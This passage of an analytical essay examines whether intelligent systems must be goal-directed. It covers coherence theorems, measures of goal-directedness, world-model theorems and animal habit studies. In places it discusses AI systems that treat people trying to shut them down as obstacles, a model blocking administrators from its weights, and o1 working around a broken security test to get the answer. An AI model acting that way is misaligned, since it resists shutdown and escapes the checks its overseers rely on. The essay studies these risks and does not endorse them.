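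Yudkowsky answers that training will remove odd preferences for circular histories, because reinforcement learning that grades later outcomes will penalise strategies that run in circles, just as natural selection did with animals. This is a fairly persuasive argument about how companies train AI systems, since they do reward success at long tasks. But it no longer relies on the theorem, and it applies only to the extent that training grades later outcomes. One sceptic imagines a school class playing a pretend stock market in which nobody cares about finishing rich and everybody wants the share prices to show funny numbers, so easy profits go untaken. Another participant in the debate replied that these pupils would soon run out of play money, leaving the market to anyone who traded sensibly. The reply works only if some pupils do want to make money, or if the teacher removes those who lose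 it.

### Gaps in an agent's preferences

Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, disputes an earlier step. He examined the theorems cited for the claim that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will follow dominated strategies, and found that none of them proves it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about losses. Dutch book arguments show that someone with inconsistent degrees of belief will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose, but they put no limits on preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated policies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

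The argument has to rely on money pumps instead, and these rest on assumptions about how the agent will behave. In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives a money pump for each of the four axioms. His pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so Thornley concentrates on completeness.

An agent can pick arbitrarily between two options without being indifferent between them, so having to do something when offered a choice doesn't make its preferences complete. Thornley tests for indifference by improving one option slightly. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose the first once it contains eleven, whereas someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*, and an agent with complete preferences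 has none.

Now suppose this person could have the egg and the dollar, but takes the album instead, and then exchanges the album for the egg alone. Neither choice goes against a preference, yet the person ends up with a dollar less than they could have had. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option you like less than one you have already turned down. Under this policy, the person keeps the album and loses nothing by their own lights, since they didn't prefer the egg alone to it. Thornley shows that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows what trades are coming, and can look ahead.

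A critic in the comments under Thornley's essay asked for a concrete example of a powerful, economically useful system that had incomplete preferences and didn't seem very dumb. Thornley replied that he was working on it. The most developed response to Thornley is *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by John Wentworth and David Lorell. They took up the question because Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to make AI systems that people can shut down.

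John and David imagine sharing a pizza. Both like sausage best and plain cheese least. In between, John ranks pepperoni over mushroom over anchovy, and David ranks anchovy over pepperoni over mushroom. Offers to replace their current pizza arrive at random, and either man can veto an offer. If they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John refuses. If they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David refuses. So the pair can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

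They can do better by signing a contract beforehand. John gives up his veto on the first exchange with some probability, and David gives up his on the second with another. They set the two probabilities so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before, but with pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which suits both. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with gaps of this kind gains by filling them in, and that a utility function then describes it. They concede that the argument assumes John and David agree about which offers are likely, and that the two plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

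The pair lose out because they refuse every exchange across a gap. Thornley's policy doesn't require that, and would let a single agent go from mushroom to anchovy to pepperoni, because neither step leaves it with something it likes less than what it turned down. A defender could answer that an agent which reliably made those exchanges would behave much as if it had a complete ranking, and Wentworth and Lorell may well be right about that. But Shah's objection would still apply even if their whole argument succeeded. They would have shown that the agent maximises the expected value of *something*, and the triviality problem returns unless there is some limit on what that may be.

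### When a goal shortens the description

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term *intentional stance* for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. In his view, we are justified in saying a system has goals when doing so helps us predict what it will do. It helps with a chess program, because predicting that the program will win is easier than predicting its moves, but not with the tax calculator, whose output anyone can work out from the tax rules.

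In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky applies the same idea to guard against targets chosen after the event. Stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the whole description of events, even counting the statement itself. For example, suppose a mouse repeatedly chooses between two paths, one of which leads to cheese, and the cheese changes sides at random. Someone who knows where the cheese was each time needs 100 bits to record 100 of the mouse's choices, one for each choice of left or right.

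Suppose the mouse takes the cheese path 90% of the time. A code built on that expectation uses about 0.15 bits for each expected choice and 3.3 bits for each surprise. That averages 0.47 bits per choice, so the record of 100 choices takes 47 bits. If it takes 20 more bits to state the hypothesis that the mouse pursues cheese with that much skill, the total is 67 bits, compared with 100 without the hypothesis. After 30 choices, the total would have been 34 bits compared with 30, so the hypothesis would not yet have shortened the description.

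Shah's recipe fails this test. Writing down a function that gives 1 to exactly what the mouse did means listing every choice the mouse made, which takes as many bits as the record itself.

Yudkowsky adds a second condition, that there must be no better description of the system that leaves out optimisation. If a coin always comes up heads, saying that it *wants* to adds nothing. The calculator also fails this condition, because describing it as wanting the correct tax bill requires stating the tax rules, which already predict every figure it prints.

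This condition makes the answer depend partly on the observer. Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need the intentional stance toward a human being, because it could predict a brain as we predict the moving parts of a machine. Human goals still wouldn't be an illusion, because the powerful mind could see the same regularity that we describe in terms of goals, even though it would have another way to describe it.

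### A score for goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turn Dennett's idea into a formal measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. They begin with a causal model, a diagram of which variables influence which. For the mouse, the cheese's position influences the mouse's movement, and both determine whether the mouse gets the cheese. The investigator chooses which variable to treat as a decision and which utility function to test, such as +1 for cheese and −1 for none.

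The next step is to work out how something pursuing that utility would behave. MacDermott and colleagues don't want to assume that it would always succeed, since a clumsy agent can still have a goal. So for every average utility that some policy could reach, they take the policy that reaches it while being otherwise as random as possible. Randomness keeps out any assumption about the system beyond its level of success. For a single decision, these policies give each option d in situation s a probability proportional to

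exp(β × expected utility of d in s)

where β sets the level of competence. At β = 0 the choice is pure chance, and as β grows it approaches perfection.

The score is the accuracy of the best of these policies as a predictor of what the system really does, minus the accuracy of a random guess:

MEG(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ_D ( log₂ π′(D | observations) − log₂ (1/n_D) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, and π′ ranges over the predicting policies. The sum is over the decisions D, each with n_D options, and E_π averages over the system's actual behaviour.

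If the mouse takes the cheese path 90% of the time, the best predictor also gives that path a probability of 0.9, which corresponds to β = ln 3, or about 1.1. Its average log-probability is

0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ −0.47

A random guess between two paths scores log₂ ½ = −1. The difference is 0.53 bits, the same amount saved per choice in the record of the mouse's choices.

| How often the mouse takes the cheese path | MEG in bits |
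|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.53 |
| 0% | 1 |

Some attempts to improve on optimisation power failed because doubling every utility changed their scores. MEG avoids this problem. Putting the utilities into the exponential formula with β fixed at 1 would not. The formula would predict that the mouse takes the cheese path 88% of the time when cheese is worth 1 and no cheese is worth −1, but 98% of the time when those values are doubled. A mouse that always took the cheese path would then score as more goal-directed under the doubled utilities, even though its behaviour was the same. Because MEG tries every β, doubling the utilities halves the best β and leaves the score unchanged.

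The maximum score grows with the number of decisions and options. A system that makes ten two-way choices perfectly scores 10 bits, while the mouse scores 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues read the score as the amount of evidence that a policy is goal-directed and not random, and a longer task can provide more evidence. The higher score therefore doesn't mean that the first system is ten times as purposeful as the mouse.

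MEG can also quantify Alexander's point about the blue robot. Suppose every room contains a blue patch and a grey box, and the robot can shoot at one or the other. In some rooms the patch is a solid object and the box is harmless. In the rest the patch is a hologram and the box is its projector. Utility is 1 if the blue disappears and 0 otherwise. The robot always shoots at the patch. If every patch is solid, it scores 1 bit. If one room in ten has a hologram, it succeeds 90% of the time and scores 0.53 bits, like the mouse. If half the rooms have holograms, it scores 0. The program is the same in all three cases, and only the proportion of holograms changes. A high score in a narrow range of tests is therefore weak evidence of what a system will do outside that range.

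The triviality problem returns if the investigator may choose any utility function after seeing the behaviour. If the function assigns 1 to shooting at whatever looks blue, the robot scores a full bit in every mixture of rooms. The tax calculator gets the top score for the goal of printing correct figures, and that score is higher than the robot's because the calculator always prints the one correct figure out of a great many. MEG does not penalise complex goals, and it has no rule like Yudkowsky's second condition that would exclude a system with a simpler mechanical description. In a version for unknown goals, the investigator specifies a class of utility functions and the formula selects the one that best predicts the behaviour. If the class includes Shah's recipe, every system that behaves predictably gets the top score.

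So the measure avoids the triviality problem only if the investigator fixes a limited class of goals in advance or penalises complicated ones. An earlier method by Orseau and colleagues, which MacDermott and colleagues describe as the closest to their own, penalises complexity by giving simpler utility functions more weight. It then calculates the probability that a system is an agent and not "just a device".

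### What the critics of measurement show

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no such score can be objective. They describe several cases in which pursuing a goal and wandering at random look the same. In one, a mouse is in a maze without cheese. In another, a stone "craves" cheese but can't move. In a third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it turns.

The formula gives all three cases a score of 0. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores 0 for any utility it can't affect, which covers the empty maze and the stone. In the black hole case, the mouse moves and always reaches the target, but it scores 0 whatever it does because every policy reaches the same utility. The most random policy that reaches that utility is a coin toss, which predicts the mouse's moves no better than chance.

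Rajcic and Søgaard anticipate this answer for the maze. They point out that if every possible behaviour scores 0, a score of 0 does not show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. This limits what anyone can conclude from a low score, but it isn't a fault in the measure, because a maze without cheese gives no evidence about what the mouse wants, so 0 is the correct score. The cases do show the need to separate wanting something from being able to get it, which is why Everitt and colleagues estimate an agent's capabilities first and then compare its behaviour with the best it could do.

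Their objection about granularity is more serious. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, or would any piece do? Would it still come if it could eat the cheese only later? Would legal ownership satisfy it? One can always add another condition to a goal's description, and often both versions fit everything the mouse has done. MEG can't distinguish them. If all the cheese in the maze is cheddar, "get cheese" and "get cheddar" score the same. An experimenter can separate those two by adding some brie, but there will always be further pairs that no one has tested.

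This objection defeats any claim to have found *the* goal of a system from a fixed set of observations. It is weaker against the claim that the system is pursuing that goal or a similar one, since a mouse that takes the cheddar 90% of the time is plainly not choosing at random. But for AI safety, the differences between similar goals may matter most. Rajcic and Søgaard use the example of a language model that blocks administrators from accessing its weights. Observers might agree that it does so reliably and still disagree about whether it aims to protect itself, follow a security rule in its instructions, or keep out one particular kind of user. These aims could lead to very different behaviour once the instructions change.

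In Rajcic and Søgaard's last case, two mice are after the same cheese. Each smells the cheese and observes the other's decision. Because each mouse's choice influences the other's, the diagram contains a loop, and MEG requires a diagram without loops. One could remove the loop by dividing the scene into moments, so that each mouse reacts to the other's previous step. But if the first mouse moves away from the cheese, the second has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the answer may depend on what the first expects the second to think. Game theorists have methods for such problems, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

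An investigator could treat the second mouse as part of the environment, with fixed habits, and score the first mouse as before. This works until the second mouse changes its habits in response to the first. That is a practical limit on measuring goals, and a severe one for AI agents that constantly deal with people and with one another, but it does not show that the mice have no goals. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that failing to measure something is not evidence of its absence, though it may be evidence of a poor model.

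They conclude that a score for goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues could accept nearly all of that, since they define goal-directedness by how well a hypothesis predicts. Abel and colleagues' argument that agency depends on an observer's frame of reference also applies here, because someone has to decide which variable counts as the decision and which outcomes the utility function may include. The score is relative to these choices, but it isn't arbitrary, just as a passenger has a definite speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground. Once an investigator has fixed the variables, the range of situations and the utility function, those choices determine whether the mouse scores 0.53 bits or 0.

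MEG is least able to show whether a system is seeking a target or avoiding it. In MacDermott and colleagues' table, a mouse that never takes the cheese path scores 1 bit, the same as a mouse that always does. They noticed this and suggest giving a negative score to a system that does worse than chance. That would be a sensible convention, but it assumes that the mouse wants what it gets. A mouse that avoids cheese would make the same choices as one that wants cheese but has its sense of direction exactly reversed.

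Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this difficulty is general. If we don't know how rational an agent is, we can't work out what it prefers from its behaviour, even if we favour the simplest explanation. People normally get round the problem by assuming that others are roughly competent at getting what they want. That assumption is reasonable for other people because they resemble us, but it is less reasonable for a neural network that fails in ways no person would. Rajcic and Søgaard think that the trouble with granularity also arises when we look inside the network, because anyone who trains a probe to detect a goal must first specify which goal to look for.

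## Must a mind have goals?

Even a perfect measure of goal-directedness wouldn't settle whether something highly intelligent could score close to zero. The coherence argument was meant to rule this out using axioms about preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares rely more on an argument that starts from what difficult work involves. Some philosophers answer this argument with a thought experiment about creatures that can't act. Psychologists have spent forty-five years testing whether animals and people keep working for rewards they no longer want.

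### The argument from hard tasks

In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares consider what an AI system would need to cure Alzheimer's disease, cancer and ageing. A simple drug might cure Alzheimer's, and a system with good chemical intuition could suggest it without much persistence. Cancer seems more likely to require a deep understanding of human biology, though they aren't sure. They think ageing would take a system that is "dogged, strategic, and goal-oriented". Such a system would have to notice what it didn't know, design experiments to find out, and change its plans when the experiments failed.

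*Learning to Want*, from the same companion, says that an AI wants something if it reliably steers the world toward certain outcomes, anticipates obstacles and adapts as circumstances change. The definition does not involve feelings. Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense*, illustrates this sense of wanting with an example he credits to Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

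The argument then runs as follows:

1. Hard problems in the real world throw up obstacles that nobody can list in advance.
2. A system can solve such problems reliably only if it keeps returning to the same target after each obstacle.
3. To keep returning to a target in this way is to want it, in the behavioural sense.
4. Skill at getting round unforeseen obstacles is general, so a system that has it will also get round obstacles outside its task, including people who try to switch it off.

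Given its definition of wanting, the argument is hard to fault. A system that chased a new target after every setback would never finish a long project, and Soares calls the connection almost tautological. The argument was still worth making in 2023, when some people were reassured that language models didn't seem to want anything. Soares replied that this was the same fact as their weakness at long projects, so the reassurance would disappear as companies fixed that weakness.

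The inference from pursuing a task to steering the world in general needs more support. A system can treat the person at its off switch as an obstacle only if its model of the world includes that person and being switched off counts as failure by its own standard. The chess engine Stockfish meets neither condition. It can represent only moves on the board as obstacles, so its persistence, though complete within the game, doesn't extend beyond it.

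Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that companies now train AI systems on a very wide range of problems, not on one board game. Their example is OpenAI's model o1, which was taking a computer-security test when the server it was supposed to break into failed to start. o1 found a way to start the server and have it print the answer. If Anyone Builds It stresses that OpenAI had trained o1 to solve puzzles in general, not to hack. This is good evidence that general training widens the range of obstacles a system will work around. But o1 was trying to finish the test, so the episode is weaker evidence that it had any aim beyond that.

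Soares also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that a system need not want what its makers trained it to pursue. Evolution could have given humans one overriding drive to reproduce, with everything else as a means to it, but it gave them separate desires for things like good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. Together these desires led early humans to leave many descendants, so an alien observer might have concluded that they were trying to maximise that number. The difference became clear when later humans invented birth control. If training works in the same way, a persistent system may turn out to have been pursuing something that only used to coincide with its task.

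A reviewer, writing later beneath Soares's essay, accepted most of this but listed three ways the outcome could still be good. A system might want to finish its task and also want to act with integrity, and the second desire could outweigh the first when they conflict, as it often does in people. Its makers might design the desire to finish so that it never makes turning against them look attractive. Or people could stay involved in each decision instead of building systems that pursue long projects on their own. The reviewer thought Soares should have discussed these possibilities, and voted against including the essay in a collection of the year's best.

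If people stay involved, the persistence comes from them. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute humanity's great achievements in science and engineering to tenacious institutions as well as individuals, and an institution can pursue a project for decades even though no single employee cares about all of it. Critics of Soares made a similar point about AI. A manager with a long-term aim can keep redirecting an employee who thinks only about today's assignment. Likewise, a person or a simple program could keep telling a language model what has just gone wrong and asking it for the best next step. Soares's defenders replied that the combined system would still want something, though it might be quite safe if it wanted only what people asked for.

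The critics and the defenders can both be right. Any system that solves a long and unpredictable problem must keep returning to its target, but the part that does the thinking need not be the part that keeps it on target. The argument from hard tasks is therefore strong evidence that the whole system must have a goal, but weaker evidence that a mind must have one.

### What competence at many goals requires

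Yudkowsky and Soares also assume that a system able to do hard things must understand the world it acts in. The roboticist Rodney Brooks disputed this in 1991, proposing that the world is its own best model, so intelligent behaviour could come from constant interaction with it, without an internal model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have an internal model of the world.

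The proof concerns a simplified world with a finite number of states. When the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the world moves to state *s′* with a fixed probability P. The agent can get from any state to any other, and can always see which state it is in. Someone gives the agent a goal, which may have several steps and several acceptable routes. In one example, a maintenance robot must deal with a broken machine, either by carrying out a fixed series of repairs or by finding an engineer and raising the alarm. The *depth* of a goal is the number of steps in its longest route.

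Richens and colleagues don't assume that the agent is rational, only that it is competent. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. With a failure rate δ of 0.04, for example, it succeeds at least 48% of the time at a goal that the best possible agent would achieve 50% of the time. The theorem states that anyone who can see how such an agent responds to different goals can work out an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

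|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an action works half the time (P = 0.5) and an agent with δ = 0.04 can handle goals of depth 11, the error in the estimate of P is at most √(0.5/9.6), or about 0.23. At depth 101, the error is at most √(0.5/96), or about 0.07, so the estimate must fall between 0.43 and 0.57.

The theorem also applies to much worse agents. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but if it maintains that rate up to depth 961, the bound is again 0.07. Rare events are a partial exception. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the first agent's bound at depth 101 is about 0.0046, more than four times the probability, so a competent agent can still know almost nothing about rare events.

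In the proof, goals work like bets. Suppose a robot must push a sticky door ten times, and the door opens on 70% of pushes. The robot's first action commits it to betting either that the door will open at most r times or that it will open more than r times. When r is 6, "more than six" has a 65% chance, so a good robot bets on that. When r is 7, "at most seven" has a 62% chance, so the robot switches. From this switch, an observer who never sees the door can infer that it opens on between 65% and 74% of pushes. With more pushes, the range narrows.

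Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions. They generated a random world with 20 states and five actions, and trained agents on records of random movement through it. At every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. But as the agents learned to handle deeper goals with a low average failure rate, the average error of the recovered model still fell in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the goal depth, as in the theorem.

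Richens and colleagues prove a different result for a *myopic agent*, one that chooses each action only for its immediate effect. Even a perfect myopic agent's choices put no useful limit on the probabilities, because the smallest error bound they can guarantee is 1, the whole range of a probability. To open a door immediately, an agent needs to know only which of two buttons is more likely to work, so it would press the same button whether the chances were 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%. An agent needs to know how large the chances are only when it has to compare plans of several steps.

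Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions. His version allows the agent to act partly at random, and to be unable to see which state it is in. Randomness lets an agent hide some of its ignorance. If its permitted failure rate is a half or more, it can toss a coin between the two bets every time, and its choices then reveal nothing. For failure rates below a half, the error for goals of depth 2n + 1 is at most

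√( 2P(1 − P)L / n ) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

For the same action and failure rate as before, the two guarantees compare as follows:

| Goal depth | Largest error, no randomness (Richens and colleagues) | Largest error, randomness allowed (Cifuentes) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

At depth 11, the guarantee for randomising agents is no better than a blind guess of 0.5, which can never be wrong by more than 0.5. At greater depths, randomness makes little difference. Cifuentes also shows that an agent that doesn't randomise only needs to master goals with two alternative routes, rather than huge numbers of them. The error then shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to (log n)/n.

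The extension to agents that can't see their surroundings is odder. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. There is no time limit, so an agent that moves at random will eventually reach the door and push it as many times as the goal requires. It only has to know which bet to choose at the start. Such an agent could achieve its goal without finding out that it had. Cifuentes points this out, and adds that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick. The result certainly fails if the goals concern only what the agent can observe, since an agent that always sees the same thing can be perfect at such goals while knowing nothing about the world beyond its observations.

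These theorems start with an agent that is good at achieving many goals and conclude that its policy contains information about the world. They give no reason to think that a system with an accurate world model must have goals. A printed table of every transition probability would be a perfect world model by this definition, but it wouldn't steer anything. The theorems also don't show that the agent has a goal of its own, because someone else supplies each goal. A robot that is equally good at mending the machine and breaking it, depending on the instruction, has no preference between the two. Richens and colleagues note that the theorems prove only that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

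The theorems do help the argument from hard tasks in a more modest way. An accurate world model is useful for any well-defined objective, including ones the agent never met in training. So a system competent at many long tasks already has much of the knowledge it would need to pursue an aim that nobody gave it, but that knowledge doesn't determine whether it has such an aim.

### Minds that want but cannot act

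In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson went further than separating knowledge from goals and tried to separate wanting from acting. He imagined the Weather Watchers, intelligent beings fixed to the ground, who think and feel and care a great deal about the weather but cannot act and have no disposition even to try. In *thought experiments on desire* (2018), the blogger Atheist Ethicist likens them to plants that desire sunshine and light rain and dislike dark clouds and downpours.

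Strawson argues against the view that wanting something is simply being disposed to bring it about. In *Wanting and Affect*, Roughley thinks Strawson's story succeeds against that view. Strawson also holds that wanting is essentially connected with pleasure and displeasure, but Roughley is less convinced that he gives an argument for this.

Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, defends Strawson's answer to the obvious objection that the Weather Watchers would act if they could, and so have a disposition to act that circumstances never trigger. A paralysed person may well have dispositions that paralysis blocks, because that person is still an agent. But the Weather Watchers would have to be turned into agents, and we can't count that among the conditions that trigger a disposition. Otherwise, a heap of chemicals would have a disposition to applaud at the end of an opera, since it would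 applaud if someone arranged it into a music lover.

Milligan adds more familiar examples, such as wanting something to have happened in the past or wanting the sun to shine at some remote date. These may seem too whimsical to be real desires, so he imagines a man whose best friend has written a paper claiming that a strange substance on a distant planet is water. The man has no interest in the planet, but he sincerely wants his friend to be right. If he understands the paper, he therefore wants the substance to be water, and this desire is real even though nothing he does could affect what the substance is.

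Atheist Ethicist contrasts the Weather Watchers with Radioman, who has a disposition to turn on every radio he finds, though he values neither turning them on nor anything that follows from it. Seen from outside, he steers the world toward a state in which the radios are playing. By the behavioural definition, the Weather Watchers want nothing, while Radioman wants the radios playing, provided he also gets round obstacles such as a missing plug. By Strawson's definition, the Weather Watchers have desires and Radioman doesn't.

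The Weather Watchers, if they are possible, are a counterexample to the claim that every mind is an optimiser, because they have a preference ordering over the weather but no influence on it. They are not a counterexample to the claim that every mind has goals, since caring about the weather is the main thing they do. An optimiser theorist might also say that they steer their own thoughts. Milligan points out that by action Strawson means public behaviour, not the kind of action involved in mental arithmetic. A Weather Watcher working out whether it would rain would presumably have to keep returning to the problem when its attention wandered. Strawson could stipulate that it lacks this ability too, but then it is less clear that the creature would be thinking and not just having one experience after another.

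The story also doesn't explain how such minds could arise. Natural selection favours brains for their effects on behaviour, so it would be strange for an intelligent brain to evolve in something that never acts. Strawson was analysing the concept of desire, so this is no objection to him. But Yudkowsky and Soares are making a prediction about the minds that evolution or training produces, and a merely conceivable mind doesn't refute it.

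Participants in an online debate about ethics and minds came closer to a workable compromise. One suggested viewing minds as a subset of optimisation processes. Another asked why not say instead that minds contain intelligence, which is the part that optimises. Evolution also optimises, and nobody would say that it has a mind. The first participant correctly replied that this was no objection, because he was treating optimisation as necessary for a mind, not sufficient.

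The sceptic then argued, more convincingly, that much of what real minds contain seems to have nothing to do with optimising the world. His opponent answered that he wouldn't confidently call any part of the brain useless for optimisation, if optimising meant making things "somewhat better" by some standard. The sceptic replied that the claim is empty if any standard will do, which is a version of the triviality problem. He proposed instead that intelligence is a specialised ability that takes over when an animal's other ways of behaving prove insufficient. This proposal makes testable predictions, unlike the claim that minds optimise by some standard.

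### Pressing for unwanted food

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food pellets looks as if it is pursuing a goal. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of whether it is, which Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson devised in 1981. After training the rat to press, the experimenter makes the food less attractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by following the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. The experimenter then puts the rat back in the box with the lever but gives it no pellets whatever it does, so it can't learn anything new about the consequences of pressing.

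Once the food has lost its value, a rat that presses *in order to* get it should press less. To do so, it has to know that pressing produces the pellets and judge the pellets by its present desires. A rat that presses only because it is in the box and sees the lever has no reason to change. Psychologists call the first pattern goal-directed and the second a habit. This method improves on watching behaviour alone, because the two kinds of rat may press equally often before the food loses its value.

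After moderate training, rats press a lever less for food they no longer want. In the classic studies, they keep pressing after extensive training. This seems to be good evidence that the same animal can at first act for a result and later act without regard to it, though an observer would see little change until the animal stopped wanting the result.

A rat in this condition still has goals. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1, but enhanced by D2, receptor antagonists* reports an experiment on rats given amphetamine, which makes habits form sooner. After the researchers paired the food with nausea, the rats pressed the lever as often as before but checked the food tray less often. So the food's loss of value affected one action but not another in the same session. When the lever began to deliver the nauseating food again, rats that had received no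 further drug before the test pressed less too. Their habit still changed when they experienced the consequences of pressing directly, even though what they knew about the food hadn't changed it.

Extensive training doesn't always make behaviour insensitive to its result, even in rats. In *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity in an action sequence task*, Garr and Delamater trained rats on a sequence of actions for either 20 or 60 days. When the reward lost its value, both groups were equally goal-directed on an overall measure of performance. A sequence can therefore become automatic, meaning fast and well practised, and still be sensitive to its result.

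### Looking for habits in people

The evidence for people is much weaker. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 volunteers to press keys for two kinds of snack when they saw certain patterns on a screen. Sixteen trained for one day and 15 for three days. Each person then ate one of the snacks until they were tired of it. Afterwards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing. For years this was the only experiment to show that longer training gives people stronger habits.

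de Wit and colleagues tried to produce the same effect five times between 2011 and 2016, and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 Cambridge students learned to avoid mild electric shocks to the left or right wrist by pressing a foot pedal. One group of 36 had two practice trials with each signal, and the other 38 had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the equipment from one wrist, told the students that no more shocks would come there, and counted how often they still pressed the pedal for it. Longer training didn't make that mistake more common. Nor did it produce habits when the researchers replaced the shocks with a loud noise, when they used a task with rewards, or in two attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment. From the size of Tricomi's effect, they had calculated that eight people in each group would be enough to detect it, and they aimed for at least 24.

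Two later teams repeated the snack experiment and also found no effect of longer training. But most people in both groups hadn't cut down on the unwanted snack, so the teams concluded that one day was enough to form a habit. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected a simpler explanation. Someone who is full of crisps may still want to win crisps to eat later. Others may press because they are bored, or because they assume that a higher score is better. All of these people have goals, but not the one the experimenter had in mind.

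To test this, they replaced the snacks with money. Volunteers pressed keys to collect diamonds and gold bars, which were worth the same. After training, the volunteers read a message saying that gold would now reduce their earnings. The analysis covered 107 students, 55 of whom had trained for one day and 52 for three. Longer training again had no significant effect on how much they cut back on gold. A statistical clustering method put 71 students in the group that changed its behaviour most, including 31 of those with one day of training (56%) and 40 of those with three (77%). If anything, more practice had made people less likely to act as if from habit, perhaps because they understood the game better.

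The students who adjusted less also tended to rate the gold as more pleasant after the announcement, although the correlation was modest, at 0.32. Some of them may have misunderstood the message and still been trying to win gold. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the data from the two snack experiments and found weaker correlations of the same kind, at 0.20 and 0.28. Inferring goals from behaviour is difficult here too, because someone who ignores a change in the value of a reward may have no goal at all, or may have a goal that the change didn't affect.

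In the other standard test, the experimenter leaves the reward as attractive as before but changes the rules so that pressing *prevents* it. A person with a strong habit should keep pressing. This test also failed to detect habit induction in humans (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025, *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*).

None of this shows that people have no habits, which would be hard to believe. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* suggests that laboratory training may be too short to produce a measurable habit, which may take weeks or months.

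In those experiments, published in 2022, repetition did lead volunteers to report acting more automatically, and those who reported this made more slips. People forced to respond very quickly in experiments give the old response even when it is now wrong, but the same people respond correctly when they have longer to prepare. So people probably do form habits, but can usually override them when they have a moment to think.

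This fits the sceptic's view that intelligence takes over when simpler ways of behaving aren't enough, and conflicts with the view that everything the mind does is optimisation. But none of these experiments found a mind without goals. The rats that kept pressing still avoided the food tray, and most of the students stopped collecting gold as soon as it cost them money.

### Were habits selected for their results?

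An optimiser theorist can reply that habits exist because of what they achieve. The rat presses the lever because pressing used to bring food, and rats form habits at all because natural selection favoured animals that did. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues give a similar account, in which habits let an animal act quickly and with little effort in stable surroundings where mistakes do little harm. An animal that formed them too readily would get stuck repeating actions in places where conditions were still changing. On this view, a habit is a stored result of earlier optimisation, and its benefits outweigh the occasional wasted lever press.

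This is probably true, but it is a large concession, because it moves the optimising from the rat at the lever to the processes that shaped the rat. If that were enough to make an action goal-directed, the tax calculator would have goals too. The reply also departs from the definition that the argument from hard tasks depends on. Soares defines wanting something as continuing to return to it despite obstacles and surprises. A rat that keeps pressing for food that would make it sick isn't doing that, however sensible the habit was when it formed.

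The theorist could appeal to a longer timescale. The rat's pressing serves no goal over a few minutes, but the habit weakens once the nauseating food starts arriving. The rat may therefore look much more like an optimiser if we follow it for a month than if we test it for ten minutes. This seems a fair point, but it means that whether an animal counts as an optimiser depends partly on how long we watch it.

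The reply helps Yudkowsky and Soares most when it is applied to new problems. Stored solutions work only while the future resembles the past in which they formed, and there is no past cure for ageing to learn from. A system that tackled such a problem with habits alone would repeat what used to work, like the overtrained rat. Habits are therefore a good reason to doubt that everything a mind does serves a goal, but a poor reason to expect that a mind without goals could do original research by itself. Much valuable work isn't original, however, and well-chosen habits might be enough for it.

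## Can one write a program that has no goal?

Most programs, like the tax calculator, have no goal of their own. A face classifier, such as the one a phone uses to recognise its owner, is a less obvious case because gradient descent, rather than a programmer, found its rules. But the finished classifier only takes in an image, carries out a fixed series of calculations and outputs a number for how well the face matches. If the room is too dark for the camera, the owner has to brighten the screen or try another angle, because the classifier does neither. Its makers built it to keep strangers out of the phone, but nothing in it adjusts what it does to bring that about.

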